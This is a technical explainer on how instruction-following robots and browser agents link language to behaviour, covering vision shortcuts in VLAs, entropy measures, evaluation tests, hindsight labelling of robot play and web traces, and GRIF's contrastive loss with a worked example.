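# How instruction-following agents connect language with behaviour

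## What it means to ground an instruction in behaviour

An instruction-following agent is a robot or computer program that acts on requests in ordinary language, such as requests about objects on a kitchen counter or buttons on a web page. Researchers call the link between the words and the things and actions they refer to "grounding". They now mostly build this link by training a system on many recordings of behaviour, some of them paired with sentences. The system must then handle sentences and scenes that were not in the recordings.

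Myers, He and colleagues (2023) give a typical request in *Goal Representations for Instruction Following*: "put the towel next to the microwave." The robot has to identify the towel, decide which part of the counter counts as "next to the microwave", and move the towel there. Other requests can be harder to interpret. Lindes and Skiker (2025), in *Challenges in Grounding Language in the Real World*, list seven kinds of clue that people use to single out an object, including colour, pointing, what the object is for ("the knife drawer") and what they have already mentioned. Verbs are no simpler, since "cook the potato" and "cook an egg" call for different movements, and "cook" on its own may only mean switching on a microwave that already has the food inside.

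If a robot is told to put the towel beside the microwave and does so, it may still not have followed the instruction. If all its training in this kitchen consisted of moving towels, it might have done the same whatever it was told. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter criterion, that a valid change of instruction in an unchanged scene should redirect the behaviour. If the robot is asked for the pot instead and nothing has been moved, its arm should go to the pot. The behaviour should also respond to changes in the scene. If the towel and the pot trade places and the request is still for the towel, the arm should go to the towel's new position. A robot that meets both conditions is using the instruction and the scene together, which is roughly what people mean when they say that it understood.

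SHRDLU, the first famous program of this kind, did not learn the link between language and behaviour. *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (Winograd, 1971) describes how it held a detailed model of what a simple robot with one hand and one eye would need to know. A person typed English sentences, and the program moved toy objects, answered questions about them and asked for clarification when context did not settle the meaning. Its world was a simulation with predefined symbols for every object, so it grounded a phrase by matching it against those symbols. Lindes and Skiker note that the system could not extend to new environments. In a 1991 interview, Winograd recalled working through the well-known sample dialogue line by line, without trying to make a program that someone else could use to move blocks.

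Later researchers replaced the hand-written mapping piece by piece. In 2002 Roy and Pentland built a robot that learned words such as "red" and "ball" by connecting speech with what it saw, and in 2011 Tellex and colleagues used a probabilistic model to link "on" and "next to" to actual places. The ALFRED benchmark of 2020 paired more than 8,000 demonstrations in simulated homes with written instructions, with three people describing each demonstration after watching the video. Researchers could use pairs like these to train a policy end to end, with one network mapping images and sentences to movements and no symbolic stage in between. This widened the range of instructions agents could follow, but it also removed the symbols that, in SHRDLU, showed which block the program had matched to "the pyramid".

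### The learning problem

At each moment, the agent uses an observation s, such as a camera image, and an instruction ℓ to choose an action a. A language-conditioned policy, written π(a|s,ℓ), assigns a probability to each action given the observation and the instruction. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of observations and actions from one attempt.

The usual way to train such a policy is behaviour cloning. People or a scripted controller carry out tasks, and training makes the recorded actions more likely under the policy by minimising the average of −log π(a|s,ℓ). Training treats the demonstrator's action at each moment as correct and gives no reward for finishing the task.

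Behaviour cloning from instructions needs trajectories labelled with sentences, which take a lot of work to collect. Myers and colleagues had about 7,000 labelled trajectories (D_L) and 47,000 unlabelled ones (D_U). The unlabelled trajectories can still be used to train a goal-conditioned policy, which receives an image of the desired result instead of a sentence. The last frame of each trajectory can serve as that image, so nobody has to write a label.

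One way to let language instructions draw on behaviour learned from goal images is to split the policy in two. An encoder f turns the instruction into a vector z = f(ℓ), the task representation, and a policy network π(a|s,z) chooses actions based on the state s and that vector. A second encoder computes z from images. If the two encoders produce similar vectors for the same task, an instruction can elicit movements that the policy learned from goal images alone. Training with a contrastive loss called InfoNCE is one way to make the vectors similar.

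Most of the robot policies in recent studies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) describes how two of them work: π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7. Each has a backbone model pretrained on images and text, and a separate action module. The backbone turns the camera images and the instruction into vectors. The action module starts from random noise and gradually refines it into a short sequence of movements. In training, its input includes a mixture (1−t)x₀ + t·x₁ of noise x₀ and a recorded sequence of actions x₁, with t chosen at random between 0 and 1, and it learns to predict the direction x₁ − x₀. This is a form of behaviour cloning, since the recorded actions remain the target. Neither model has a dedicated component for grounding, so any connection between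 the word "towel" and the towel on the counter has to be learned from pretraining and the robot demonstrations.

### When the sentence adds nothing

Whether training produces that tie depends a good deal on what the dataset leaves uncertain. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, measure this with conditional entropy. H(T|x) is the number of bits of uncertainty about the task T that remain for someone who knows the cue x. With the scene as the cue,

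H(T|s) = −Σ_s p(s) Σ_t p(t|s) log₂ p(t|s),

where p(s) is the share of demonstrations from scene s, and p(t|s) is the share of those that show task t. H(T|ℓ) is the same sum taken over instructions. If every task has equally many demonstrations, the scene version simplifies, as Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) show in *RoboFollow*, to Σ_s (K_s/K) log₂ K_s. Here K_s is the number of tasks in scene s and K the total over all scenes.

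For example, a kitchen robot might have two possible tasks in each of two scenes. At the counter, it can put either the towel or the pot next to the microwave. At the table, it can put either the spoon or the cup on a tray. An operator records 50 towel demonstrations at the counter and 50 spoon demonstrations at the table, and labels all of them "tidy up". In this data, the scene alone identifies the task, so the entropy of the task given the scene is H(T|s) = log₂ 1 = 0. The label fits two equally common tasks, so knowing only the label leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the task.

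Suppose the operator now records 25 demonstrations of each of the four tasks, using a different sentence for each task. Each scene has two tasks, so H(T|s) = ½·log₂ 2 + ½·log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The sentence alone identifies the task, so H(T|ℓ) = 0.

| Dataset | Bits left when the scene is known | Bits left when the sentence is known |
|---|---|---|
| Towel and spoon only, all labelled "tidy up" | 0 | 1 |
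| All four tasks, one sentence each | 1 | 0 |
| Towel and spoon only, one sentence each | 0 | 0 |

The last row is the difficult case because either cue is enough by itself. Much real data looks like this. Chen and colleagues find both entropies near zero in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, except in its Goal suite, where ten tasks share one scene. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, a 2025 paper on VLA training, describes the same problem in most VLA datasets. For example, a visible drawer largely predicts that the instruction will be about opening or closing it.

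*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) gives the lowest loss that behaviour cloning can reach as H(a|s,ℓ), the uncertainty in the demonstrator's action a given the scene s and the instruction ℓ. A policy that never receives the instruction can reach H(a|s) at best. The difference between the two is the mutual information I(ℓ;a|s), and Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *LangForce* that it cannot exceed H(ℓ|s), the uncertainty about the instruction given the scene. When the scene reveals the instruction, that bound is zero. Reading the instruction then cannot lower the loss, and a policy that picks the action from the scene alone (a vision shortcut) fits the demonstrations just as well.

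Lian and colleagues checked this by training a VLA with the instruction masked out. On 24 tasks in RoboCasa, a simulated household benchmark, it succeeded 44.6% of the time, against 47.8% for the version that received instructions. It scored 99.6% on LIBERO's Object suite. On the Goal suite, which has ten tasks in one scene, it scored 9.8%, about what blind guessing would give, while the full model scored 97.4%.

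A policy can fail to ground a sentence even when the sentence identifies the task. In the four-task kitchen, if the towel always starts in the same spot, "put the towel next to the microwave" fixes the whole movement. An instruction-keyed policy can then treat the sentence as a label for that movement without ever locating the towel. New demonstrations with the towel elsewhere would make this shortcut fail, but H(T|ℓ) would stay at exactly zero. The entropy of task labels can therefore warn of a problem in a dataset, but a value of zero does not guarantee a grounded policy.

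### Four kinds of test

The loss cannot settle the question, so researchers test the trained system. The easiest test is retrieval, which doesn't require running the policy. Researchers encode a batch of held-out trajectories and their instructions, then check whether each instruction lies closest to its own trajectory. Myers and colleagues used batches of 256 and counted a hit when the right trajectory was among the nearest five, which would happen by chance about 2% of the time. A high score means that the representation distinguishes the tasks in the batch, but it doesn't show whether the policy acts on the distinction. A high score can also be easy to achieve: if only one trajectory in the batch contains a towel, detecting the towel is enough to match it to its instruction.

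A readout examines the policy's internal vectors, usually with a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to recover, say, the requested object from them. Jiang and colleagues trained probes on π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, using ten LIBERO scenes with six possible targets in each, and recovered the target almost perfectly. In behavioural tests, however, when the instruction named a different object in view, the four policies they tested went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the requested one in 0.5% to 13.0%. The probe's success is perhaps unsurprising, since it reads vectors at the positions of the instruction's own words.

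Readouts can also mislead about what matters in a state. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports an experiment with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's internal state as a few active features. Averaging π0.5's internal state over its 50 action positions before this step reduced the robot's task success from 89.9% to 3.3%, although the reconstruction still accounted for more than 95% of the variance.

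Testing whether an internal state influences behaviour requires changing that state. In activation patching, Wulff and Cangelosi run a policy on a correct instruction and store its internal activations. They then run it on a corrupted instruction, such as one with "left" in place of "right". Finally, they repeat the corrupted run but paste in the stored activations at one chosen layer. If the predicted action moves back towards the demonstrated one, that layer carries information that affects the action. Both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 reacted strongly to reversed directions and to an empty instruction, but only weakly to the names of absent objects. Because the method always compares against the original demonstration, it shows whether and where language affects the action but, as Wulff and Cangelosi acknowledge, not whether the model interpreted the language correctly.

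Chen and colleagues intervened while the robot was moving. Each time π0.5 computed its next actions, they replaced its stored representation with one from a different task, leaving the scene and the instruction unchanged. The arm ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 runs, compared with none of 200 controls. This is good evidence that the representation steers the choice of target. But the robot never completed the other task. The replacement representation also contained the other task's image as well as its sentence, so the effect cannot be attributed to the sentence alone.

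The remaining test is to change the input and watch what the agent does. The kind of change determines what the test shows. Chen and colleagues separate nuisance changes, which leave the required action the same, from counterfactual changes, which make a different action correct. For the towel request, "Set the towel down by the microwave" is a nuisance change and "Put the pot next to the microwave" is a counterfactual one. A policy that ignores language altogether will pass a test that uses only the nuisance change.

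A single counterfactual change may not distinguish between two explanations. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) swaps the requested object with another one and keeps the instruction, and five of six VLAs reach for the place where the requested object stood in training. Such a policy might be recognising either the scene or the sentence and repeating the movement that goes with it. The study therefore also keeps the scene unchanged and asks for another object in it. A policy that relies on the scene should go where it always goes, one that relies on the sentence should go to where the newly named object stood in its own training scene, and a grounded policy should go to the object.

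A failed task doesn't show whether the robot chose the wrong task or carried out the right one badly. *MESA* (2026), an evaluation framework for robot policies, defines a language following rate L = S/(S+D), where S is the rate of completing the requested task and D is the rate of completing some other feasible task in the scene. A policy with S = 30% and D = 10% gets 0.75, but so does one with S = 3% and D = 1%, which rarely completes any task. L should therefore be reported with S.

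Changing the target does not test everything an instruction can ask for. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) separates completing the named task from obeying instructions about how to perform it, and finds that current VLAs do not reliably obey the instructions about how. Even a well-designed behavioural test cannot show where inside the policy a failure arose, which requires readouts and interventions.

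### What 105 papers reported

*What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) audited 105 papers on language in robots and other embodied agents for this kind of evidence. Task success measures the complete system, so a better score may come from better perception, more robot data or a better controller. The paper cites CogACT, a VLA from 2024, in which changing the action module while keeping the vision-language part fixed changed success substantially. Someone who saw only the two scores might have concluded that the robot had got better at understanding instructions.

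Each paper was classified by the job language was supposed to do, such as defining the task or feeding directly into movement, and by which of five kinds of evidence the paper reported for that job. A paper with one or more qualifying claims about language counts once.

| Evidence | What the paper had to report | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Route | A traceable path from language-derived content to the part of the agent that uses it | 105 |
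| Targeted test | A change to that content or its interface, with a consequence for behaviour | 97 |
| Check against the world | A comparison of the content with sensing, simulator state, annotations or physical outcomes | 76 |
| Feedback | An observed outcome that led to a revision and changed a later decision or attempt | 30 |
| Isolation | A matched comparison that addresses the main rival explanation | 85 |

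Under the coding rules, outperforming other complete systems does not count as a targeted test or as isolation, and restarting the same attempt unchanged does not count as feedback. The count of 105 for routes does not show how common routes are, because the audit excluded papers without one.

Isolation is present in 81% of the papers, but the gaps include prominent VLAs. For OpenVLA and GR00T N1, Guo and colleagues recorded only a route. For RT-2 and π0, the predecessor of π0.5, they recorded a route and a targeted test but no isolation. In these models, language feeds directly into the network that produces the movement, which makes its contribution harder to test separately.

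The percentages describe only this collection of papers. The team screened the most-cited tenth of 1,478 search results and added 70 papers from their own reading and citation tracing before the final selection. Screening by citation count favours older work. One author led the coding and the others discussed ambiguous cases, but nobody independently coded the papers a second time.

Even the 97 targeted tests are weaker evidence than they may sound, because any effect on behaviour is enough to qualify. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the instruction with a random sentence on LIBERO's Object suite, π0.5's success rate fell from 98.2% to 64.9%, which would qualify. Yet when they changed the instruction to name a different object in the same suite, π0.5 still went for the original object 86.5% of the time.

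## Labelling behaviour after it was recorded: robot play and browser agents

Dataset builders usually write an instruction first, such as "put the towel next to the microwave", and then have a demonstrator carry it out. In hindsight labelling, the behaviour is recorded first, and a person or program then writes an instruction that it would have satisfied, so that the recording can serve as a demonstration. The idea comes from hindsight experience replay, a 2017 reinforcement-learning method that treats a failed attempt at one goal as a success at whatever the agent reached instead. Relabelling is mechanical when goals are states, because the recording already contains the state reached. It takes more judgement when goals are sentences, because several sentences are usually true of the same recording and a person or program has to choose one.

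### Seven hours of robot play

*Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data* (Lynch and Sermanet, 2020) applied the idea to a simulated robot arm at a desk with a sliding door, a drawer, a block and three buttons. People had operated the arm for about seven hours without a set task. A program cut this "play" into about 10 million overlapping windows of one to two seconds and used the last frame of each window as a goal image.

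Annotators wrote sentences for 10,000 randomly chosen windows, about 0.1% of the total. Each annotator watched a looping clip, with its first and last frames alongside, and typed an answer to the question "How do I go from start to finish?" Lynch and Sermanet expected people to ask a robot to "open the drawer" without specifying where its fingers should go, so they told annotators to describe only the main actions, as they would to another person. The labels were still uneven. Some describe a complete action ("press the red button and then release it"), while others describe part of a movement ("slightly close your hand") or just say "do nothing". Cutting clips at random probably made this unavoidable, since a window can end before the hand reaches the button.

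The resulting policy, LangLfP, has the split design described earlier, with one encoder f for sentences and another, g, for goal images. Each training step draws a batch of windows with goal images and a batch with sentences. The same policy network has to predict the recorded actions in both, and the loss is the average

L = −½ [ Σ log π(a|s, g(image)) + Σ log π(a|s, f(ℓ)) ].

(The full model also has a latent variable for the different ways of reaching one goal.) This loss does not compare the vector for a sentence with the vector for a goal image, so any agreement between the two encoders has to arise because one network acts on both. Most of the motor control therefore comes from unlabelled windows, and the 10,000 sentences are mainly needed to train f to invoke it.

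| Policy | Training data | Task given as | 18 single tasks | Chains of four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangBC | 1,800 demonstrations of the test tasks, all labelled | Sentence | 20.0% | 7.1% |
| LangLfP, less play | About 1.5 hours of play, plus labelled windows | Sentence | 47.1% | 25.0% |
| LfP | 7 hours of play, no sentences | Goal image | 66.4% | 53.0% |
| LangLfP | 7 hours of play, 10,000 labelled windows | Sentence | 68.6% | 52.1% |
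| LangLfP with a pretrained sentence encoder | The same | Sentence | 74.1% | 61.8% |

LangLfP did about as well when given a sentence as the older LfP policy did when given an image of the result, so labelling a very small share of the data was enough for sentences to trigger skills that the network had learned from images. LangLfP's lead over LangBC is harder to interpret, because LangBC also had fewer labelled clips. But LangLfP still scored more than twice as high as LangBC when its play data was cut to the same total length as the demonstrations, which suggests that varied play teaches more than repeated demonstrations of 18 tasks.

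The chains are reasonable evidence that the policy used the sentences. All 925 take place at the same desk, so the policy could infer little about the next task from the scene alone. The test was otherwise easy, because 74.3% of the test sentences also occurred in the training data and the desk held only one block, so the policy never had to work out which block a sentence meant. On roughly 15,000 reworded instructions, LangLfP succeeded 37.6% of the time, or 60.2% with the pretrained encoder. Lynch and Sermanet stress that these instructions test new wordings for a fixed set of behaviours.

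### CALVIN and HULC

*CALVIN* (Mees, Hermann and colleagues, 2021) is a public benchmark with a similar desk but three coloured blocks, so some instructions differ only in a colour word. Three untrained people played in simulation for 24 hours through a virtual-reality headset, told only to explore without dropping things off the table. A program labelled 1% of this data with sentences. It compares the simulator's state at the start and end of a clip with the definitions of 34 tasks. When a task fits, the program gives the clip a sentence written for that task, taken from a set of more than 400 by crowd workers.

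This avoids the annotators' mistakes but limits what the language can describe. A clip in which the hand only reaches for a button gets no sentence, and every sentence, however it is worded, describes one of 34 changes in the simulator.

On CALVIN's long test, which gives five instructions in a row, Lynch and Sermanet's method completed an average of only 0.41 before failing. HULC, which Mees, Hermann and Burgard (2022) presented in *What Matters in Language Conditioned Robotic Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, reached 2.64. Much of that gain came from predicting relative hand movements instead of absolute positions, a change unrelated to language that raised the older method's average to 1.82. HULC also uses a transformer to infer a plan from a stretch of video, stores the plan as discrete codes, and leaves the fine movements to a policy whose only camera input comes from the gripper.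 It adds a contrastive loss that pulls the vector for a video window towards its own sentence and away from the other sentences in the batch.

Mees and colleagues then removed these parts one at a time. Without the loss linking language and video, the average fell from 2.64 to 2.29 instructions, and the share of chains completed in full fell from 28.3% to 21.8%. Success on the first instruction fell only from 82.7% to 80.1%. Replacing the loss with one that trained the network to predict the sentence's vector from the video gave an average of 2.45. Replacing it with a classifier trained to tell matched from mismatched pairs gave 2.29, the same as leaving the loss out.

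Averages over three training runs varied by only 0.05 to 0.07, so the effect looks real. Other choices mattered more: replacing the sentence encoder with BERT, an older language model, lowered the average to 2.03, and removing random image shifts lowered it to 1.99. The ablation doesn't show whether the gain comes from better matching of colour words or just from better visual features.

In another ablation, the policy learned a shortcut of the kind described in the previous section. Adding readings of the arm's own position to its input lowered the average to 2.20, and the team observed that the policy relied too heavily on where the arm started. HULC also performed poorly in a new scene. When trained in three of CALVIN's four scenes and tested in the fourth, it completed an average of 0.67 instructions.

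HULC is now used mainly as a baseline, and *DreamFormer* (2026) describes it as a robust one on CALVIN. Vision-language models can now write the labels. In *CAST* (2025), such a model labels robot recordings in hindsight and also proposes counterfactual instructions for things the robot could have done from the same situation. A policy trained on real robot data supplies the matching actions. This helps because ordinary hindsight labelling can only describe what happened. If the robot always opened the drawer in one kitchen, every accurate label from that kitchen will be about the drawer. *LA4VLA* (2026) cuts existing demonstrations into short segments, pairs each with a low-level description, and trains on the resulting 33,000 episodes without camera images, so that the policy cannot learn to rely on the images and ignore the words.

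### Browser agents that explore first

A language model that operates a browser may have the label "Date" beside a box but no information about whether the box accepts typing or needs a click on a calendar. *BAGEL* (Murty, Manning and colleagues, 2024) had a model act on web pages without any instruction and then write an instruction for what it had done. The model then attempted that instruction and wrote a new one for the new attempt. This continued for up to five rounds, until a check with a separate prompt found that the instruction matched the recorded actions. On the ten hardest tasks in MiniWoB++, a set of small artificial web pages, the average score rose from 46.8 to 61.0 when the model's prompt included pairs of instructions and recorded actions similar to the task. Without the repeated rounds, it rose only to 53.0. BAGEL did no fine-tuning.

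*NNetNav* (Murty, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) scaled this up to real websites and did fine-tune a model. The common alternative was to show a language model a site's home page, have it invent tasks, and record an agent attempting them. Some invented tasks are impossible, such as deleting a forum post that the user has no right to delete. The model also misses tasks deeper in the site that the home page doesn't hint at. Exploring first avoids both problems, at least in principle, because any recorded behaviour must have been possible and the agent can look beyond the home page.

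Suppose an agent opens a browser's main menu, clicks "Settings" and then "Privacy", and turns off a switch marked "Tracking". NNetNav's method would handle this trace of four clicks as follows.

1. Explore. The model receives an invented user persona and a text version of the current page, but no task. It may take up to 40 actions.
2. Describe. After each action, the model compares the page before and after and writes a sentence or two about the difference. For the last click this matters, because the same click would have turned tracking on if it had been off.
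3. Label. After every four actions, the model reads the descriptions so far and guesses what instruction the user gave.
4. Filter. A further prompt grades how well the trace carries out that instruction, and the system converts the grade into a pass or a fail. After a pass, it stores the pair and exploration continues. After a fail, it abandons the episode.
5. Rewrite. Exploration is often roundabout, so for each recorded page the model now chooses the action it would take given the label, and this replaces the original action. Another prompt adds the final "stop".
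6. Fine-tune. A smaller model learns by behaviour cloning to produce the actions, along with the reasoning that precedes them.

The filter in step 4 assumes that a complex task consists of simpler tasks that people can also describe. If nobody can say what the first eight actions were for, eight more are unlikely to turn the sequence into a describable task. On WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on working copies of websites, the system abandoned more than 60% of episodes by the sixteenth action.

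Llama-3.1-70B did all the exploring and labelling in the main run, on 15 live websites and WebArena's five. It also made two further attempts at each instruction, and the system kept the best of the three. This produced 10,272 demonstrations, or about 100,000 steps. Fine-tuning on the WebArena portion raised the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B from 1.0% to 16.3% on WebArena. Fine-tuning on the live sites raised it from 4.4% to 35.2% on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on live websites. GPT-4 without fine-tuning had scored 14.1% on WebArena and 33.5% on WebVoyager. The model trained only on live sites reached 9.5% on WebArena, so the skills were partly tied to particular sites.

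A smaller controlled experiment, with GPT-4o mini producing the data, compared inventing tasks first with labelling behaviour afterwards. Inventing tasks first gave 4.2% on WebArena and 0.28 on eight MiniWoB++ tasks, the latter no better than the untrained model. Labelling afterwards gave 7.2% and 0.48. When Murty and colleagues kept NNetNav's instructions but had an agent carry them out afresh, the scores were 6.0% and 0.36, so the original traces had some value beyond the instructions written for them.

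### One trace, three instructions

The four-click trace satisfies "open the settings page", "find the privacy options" and "turn off tracking", and a policy will learn something different from each label.

Suppose the labeller writes "open the settings page" for 100 traces. In 80 of them the agent stops on that page, and in the other 20 it goes on to the privacy options and switches tracking off. The policy with the lowest behaviour cloning loss matches these proportions, so on the settings page it stops with probability 0.8 and clicks "Privacy" with probability 0.2. A user who only wanted to look at the settings would have tracking switched off one time in five, because the policy has learned this as one way to carry out the instruction.

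If the labeller always names the last thing that happened, the trace becomes a demonstration of "turn off tracking", which avoids the problem. But "open the settings page" then has no demonstrations unless a trace ends on that page. "Find the privacy options" falls between the two, and whether the agent learns to touch the switch when given that instruction depends entirely on which traces the labeller gave that label.

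The timing of labels therefore matters as much as their wording. Labelling after every click could pair each sentence with the clicks that complete it, with two for the settings page, three for the privacy options and four for tracking. NNetNav labels only after every fourth action, so this trace would yield one pair, probably about tracking. Storing all three sentences with the complete trace would keep the ambiguity and would also conflict with a contrastive loss, which assumes that each behaviour matches one sentence.

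Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2024) deliberately chose a broader level of description in *OS-Genesis*. Their system clicks through the controls of phone apps and websites by fixed rules, using a language model only to fill in text fields. For each click, GPT-4o compares the screens before and after, writes a small instruction, then guesses a larger goal that the click might serve. In the paper's example, "click the dropdown to display options" becomes "configure application settings". The recorded click does not accomplish the larger goal, so GPT-4o attempts that goal from scratch, and the agent trains on this new attempt.

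The idea for the task thus comes from hindsight, and the demonstration comes later. In the browser example, the click on the switch might lead to the instruction "make my browsing more private". GPT-4o might then turn off tracking, clear cookies or do both, and its choice determines what the instruction comes to mean.

With 1,000 such trajectories, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 17.41% on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks. The strongest baseline scored 9.82% with 1,500 trajectories built from tasks that GPT-4o invented in advance. Training on trajectories of GPT-4o carrying out 500 human-written tasks also worked less well, partly because some of the tasks did not fit the state of the app.

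### What the filters catch

A filter that checks whether a trace carries out its instruction can reject "delete the browsing history" for the four-click trace. "Change a setting" is harder to reject because it is true. NNetNav's grading prompt is also lenient, giving 4 out of 5 to a trace that completed more than 70% of the task. BAGEL's rounds could make a vague instruction specific, but they stop at the first pair judged to match, so a label that is true but vague can pass immediately.

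BAGEL even kept some plainly false labels. When Murty and colleagues checked its pairs by hand and removed those whose trace did not carry out the instruction, the MiniWoB++ average rose by a further 7 points. But wrongly labelled examples could be useful. On ToolQA, where a model answers questions using databases and other tools, shuffling the instructions among the example traces lowered the score by 0.8 points, and the shuffled examples still helped more than having no examples.

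Sun and colleagues concluded that strict filtering wastes data. Their grader scores each trajectory from 1 to 5, and training draws trajectories in proportion to their scores. A trajectory with a score of 1 is drawn a fifth as often as one with a score of 5, so bad pairs become rarer without disappearing. Training only on complete trajectories did slightly better on broad instructions but worse on single steps.

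Logeswaran, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-Grained Evaluation*, break the instruction into conditions that a judge can check separately. For a task d and a page o, the constraint satisfaction rate is

CSR_d(o) = (1/n) Σ_i 1[f(c_i|o,d) = v_i],

where v_i is the required value of condition c_i, f is the judge's reading of the page, and the bracket counts 1 if they agree. "Turn off tracking" might have two conditions, that the privacy options are open and that tracking is off. The trace then scores ½ after the third click and 1 after the fourth.

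For each trace, the system keeps only the shortest beginning that reaches the trace's highest score. It therefore cuts the overlong demonstration of "open the settings page" after the second click, when the instruction's one condition is met. If the agent gives up early, the system deletes the unmet conditions from the instruction. A failed search for a Hilton hotel in New Orleans for three people thus becomes a successful search for a Hilton hotel in New Orleans. Of 150,000 trajectories, about 16,000 met every condition, but about 65,000 had a usable beginning. To reduce errors, the system kept an example only if two different judge models agreed on it.

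This kind of relabelling can only make an instruction less demanding, so the relabelled data will lean towards easier tasks. *AgentHER* (2026), which also relabels failed traces according to what they did accomplish, acknowledges the related danger that a biased judge could make some kinds of goal too common in the training data. Relabelling is attractive because it is cheap. Processing 3,000 trajectories took 26 minutes and cost $2.98.

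### Writing the task late and running it again

Lù and Reddy (2026), in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, use exploration to create tasks and then collect a clean demonstration of each one. A model explores a site as an invented user, then writes a task and hints for checking it, for example that a confirmation message should appear. Another copy of the model receives only the task and a freshly reset site. A judge uses the hints to check the new trace. In the running example, the model would find the tracking switch while exploring, the task would be to turn tracking off, and the hint would give the expected position of the switch. The agent's trace could then end when the task is done and include none of the wandering from the exploration.

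Gemini 3 Pro filled all these roles. It attempted 3,000 tasks, and the judge accepted 2,322 of the attempts. Fine-tuning on the accepted attempts raised Qwen3.5-9B from 31.0% to 41.5% on WebArena, and from 33.3% to 51.5% on basic tasks in WorkArena, which uses business software that was not in the training data. The gap between the WebArena result and NNetNav's 16.3% reflects the starting model more than the labelling, since NNetNav's Llama-3.1-8B began at 1.0%. Lù and Reddy also tested on only 381 of WebArena's 812 tasks. Their experiments don't show whether the fresh run is better than the original trace, though NNetNav's small comparison had favoured the original.

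The two orders have become harder to tell apart, and sources disagree about where InSTA, a collection of 150,000 web trajectories, belongs. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) lists it with BAGEL and OS-Genesis as a method that derives tasks in reverse, while Lù and Reddy classify it as defining its tasks before execution.

*OS-Wizard* (2026) also collects traces through exploration, but in specialised desktop programs such as ChimeraX, which a general model doesn't know well enough to explore usefully. It gives the model manuals and tutorials to read, and returns to important intermediate states to try other routes. *Terminal Agents*, a 2026 survey of agents that work through a command line, points out that keeping only successful traces discards the failed installations and abandoned repairs from which an agent could learn to recover. According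 to *CUA-Master* (2026), it is still hard to combine diverse tasks, controlled difficulty, reliable checking and efficient execution.

Some developers now use recorded traces only to start training. *OpenWebRL* (2026) fine-tunes its agent on 412 successful runs by a larger model, covering 70 websites, then continues with reinforcement learning on the live web. It deliberately uses few runs because too much imitation at the start may limit what the agent learns afterwards.

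## Matching instructions to changes in a scene: GRIF

LangLfP, the robot-play policy from 2020, had no loss that compared its sentence vectors with its goal-image vectors. In 2023, Myers and colleagues added one in GRIF (Goal Representations for Instruction Following), which they built for their 7,000 labelled and 47,000 unlabelled robot trajectories. They also removed GRIF's parts one at a time and tested its task representation without the robot, which makes GRIF the clearest early test of contrastive alignment.

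### Why the start image matters

Suppose the last frame of a recording shows a pan in the middle of a counter, along with a towel, a knife and a pepper. The robot may have moved the pan there from either side, so both "move the pan to the left" and "move the pan to the right" fit the frame. Or it may have moved one of the other objects and not touched the pan. Comparing the last frame with the first shows which object moved and in which direction.

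GRIF's image encoder h therefore maps the start image s₀ and the goal image g together to one task representation, h(s₀, g). (In LangLfP, g stood for the image encoder.) The sentence encoder is still f. Myers and colleagues add that using pairs makes the representation easier to learn, because the encoder can discard most of what the images contain and represent mainly the difference between them.

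The vector f(ℓ) depends only on the sentence, so "put the towel next to the microwave" gives the same vector in every kitchen, wherever the towel is. To match it, h(s₀, g) must capture that a towel ended up beside a microwave and leave out the exact positions. The policy network then has to find the towel in the current camera image.

### The two InfoNCE terms

GRIF measures agreement by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

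C(s, g, ℓ) = cos(f(ℓ), h(s, g)).

This is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Training takes one labelled trajectory as the positive example and k others as negatives. It minimises L_task = L_lang→goal + L_goal→lang, where

L_lang→goal = −log [ e^(C(s⁺,g⁺,ℓ⁺)/τ) / ( e^(C(s⁺,g⁺,ℓ⁺)/τ) + Σᵢ e^(C(sᵢ⁻,gᵢ⁻,ℓ⁺)/τ) ) ]

L_goal→lang = −log [ e^(C(s⁺,g⁺,ℓ⁺)/τ) / ( e^(C(s⁺,g⁺,ℓ⁺)/τ) + Σⱼ e^(C(s⁺,g⁺,ℓⱼ⁻)/τ) ) ]

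Here s⁺, g⁺ and ℓ⁺ are the start image, goal image and instruction of the positive trajectory. In the first term, sᵢ⁻ and gᵢ⁻ are the start and goal images of the i-th negative. In the second, ℓⱼ⁻ is the instruction of the j-th negative. Both sums run from 1 to k, and the logarithm is natural. The temperature τ is positive, and lowering it increases the effect of small differences in similarity.

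The fraction in the first term is the probability of choosing a particular pair of images from k + 1 pairs, given the sentence. A pair's odds grow exponentially with its similarity to the sentence. The fraction in the second term is the probability of choosing a particular sentence, given the images.

The towel request, with τ = 0.1 and three negatives, shows how the first term behaves. The true pair of images has similarity 0.8, and the negatives have 0.3, 0.1 and 0.0. Suppose the last negative is instead a trajectory from the same kitchen in which the robot puts the pot next to the microwave. Its similarity is 0.75 because its images look much like the right ones.

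| | Last negative from another scene | Last negative from the same scene |
|---|---|---|
| True pair, similarity 0.8 | e^8 = 2981.0 | e^8 = 2981.0 |
| Negative at 0.3 | e^3 = 20.1 | e^3 = 20.1 |
| Negative at 0.1 | e^1 = 2.7 | e^1 = 2.7 |
| Last negative | e^0 = 1.0 | e^7.5 = 1808.0 |
| Sum | 3004.8 | 4811.8 |
| Probability of the true pair | 0.992 | 0.620 |
| Loss | 0.008 | 0.479 |

With the first set of negatives, the encoders have almost nothing left to learn. They learn from the slope of the loss, which for each negative equals its probability divided by τ. This slope is about 0.003 for the negative at 0.0 and about 3.8 for the one at 0.75, so the same-scene trajectory has over a thousand times more influence on the encoders.

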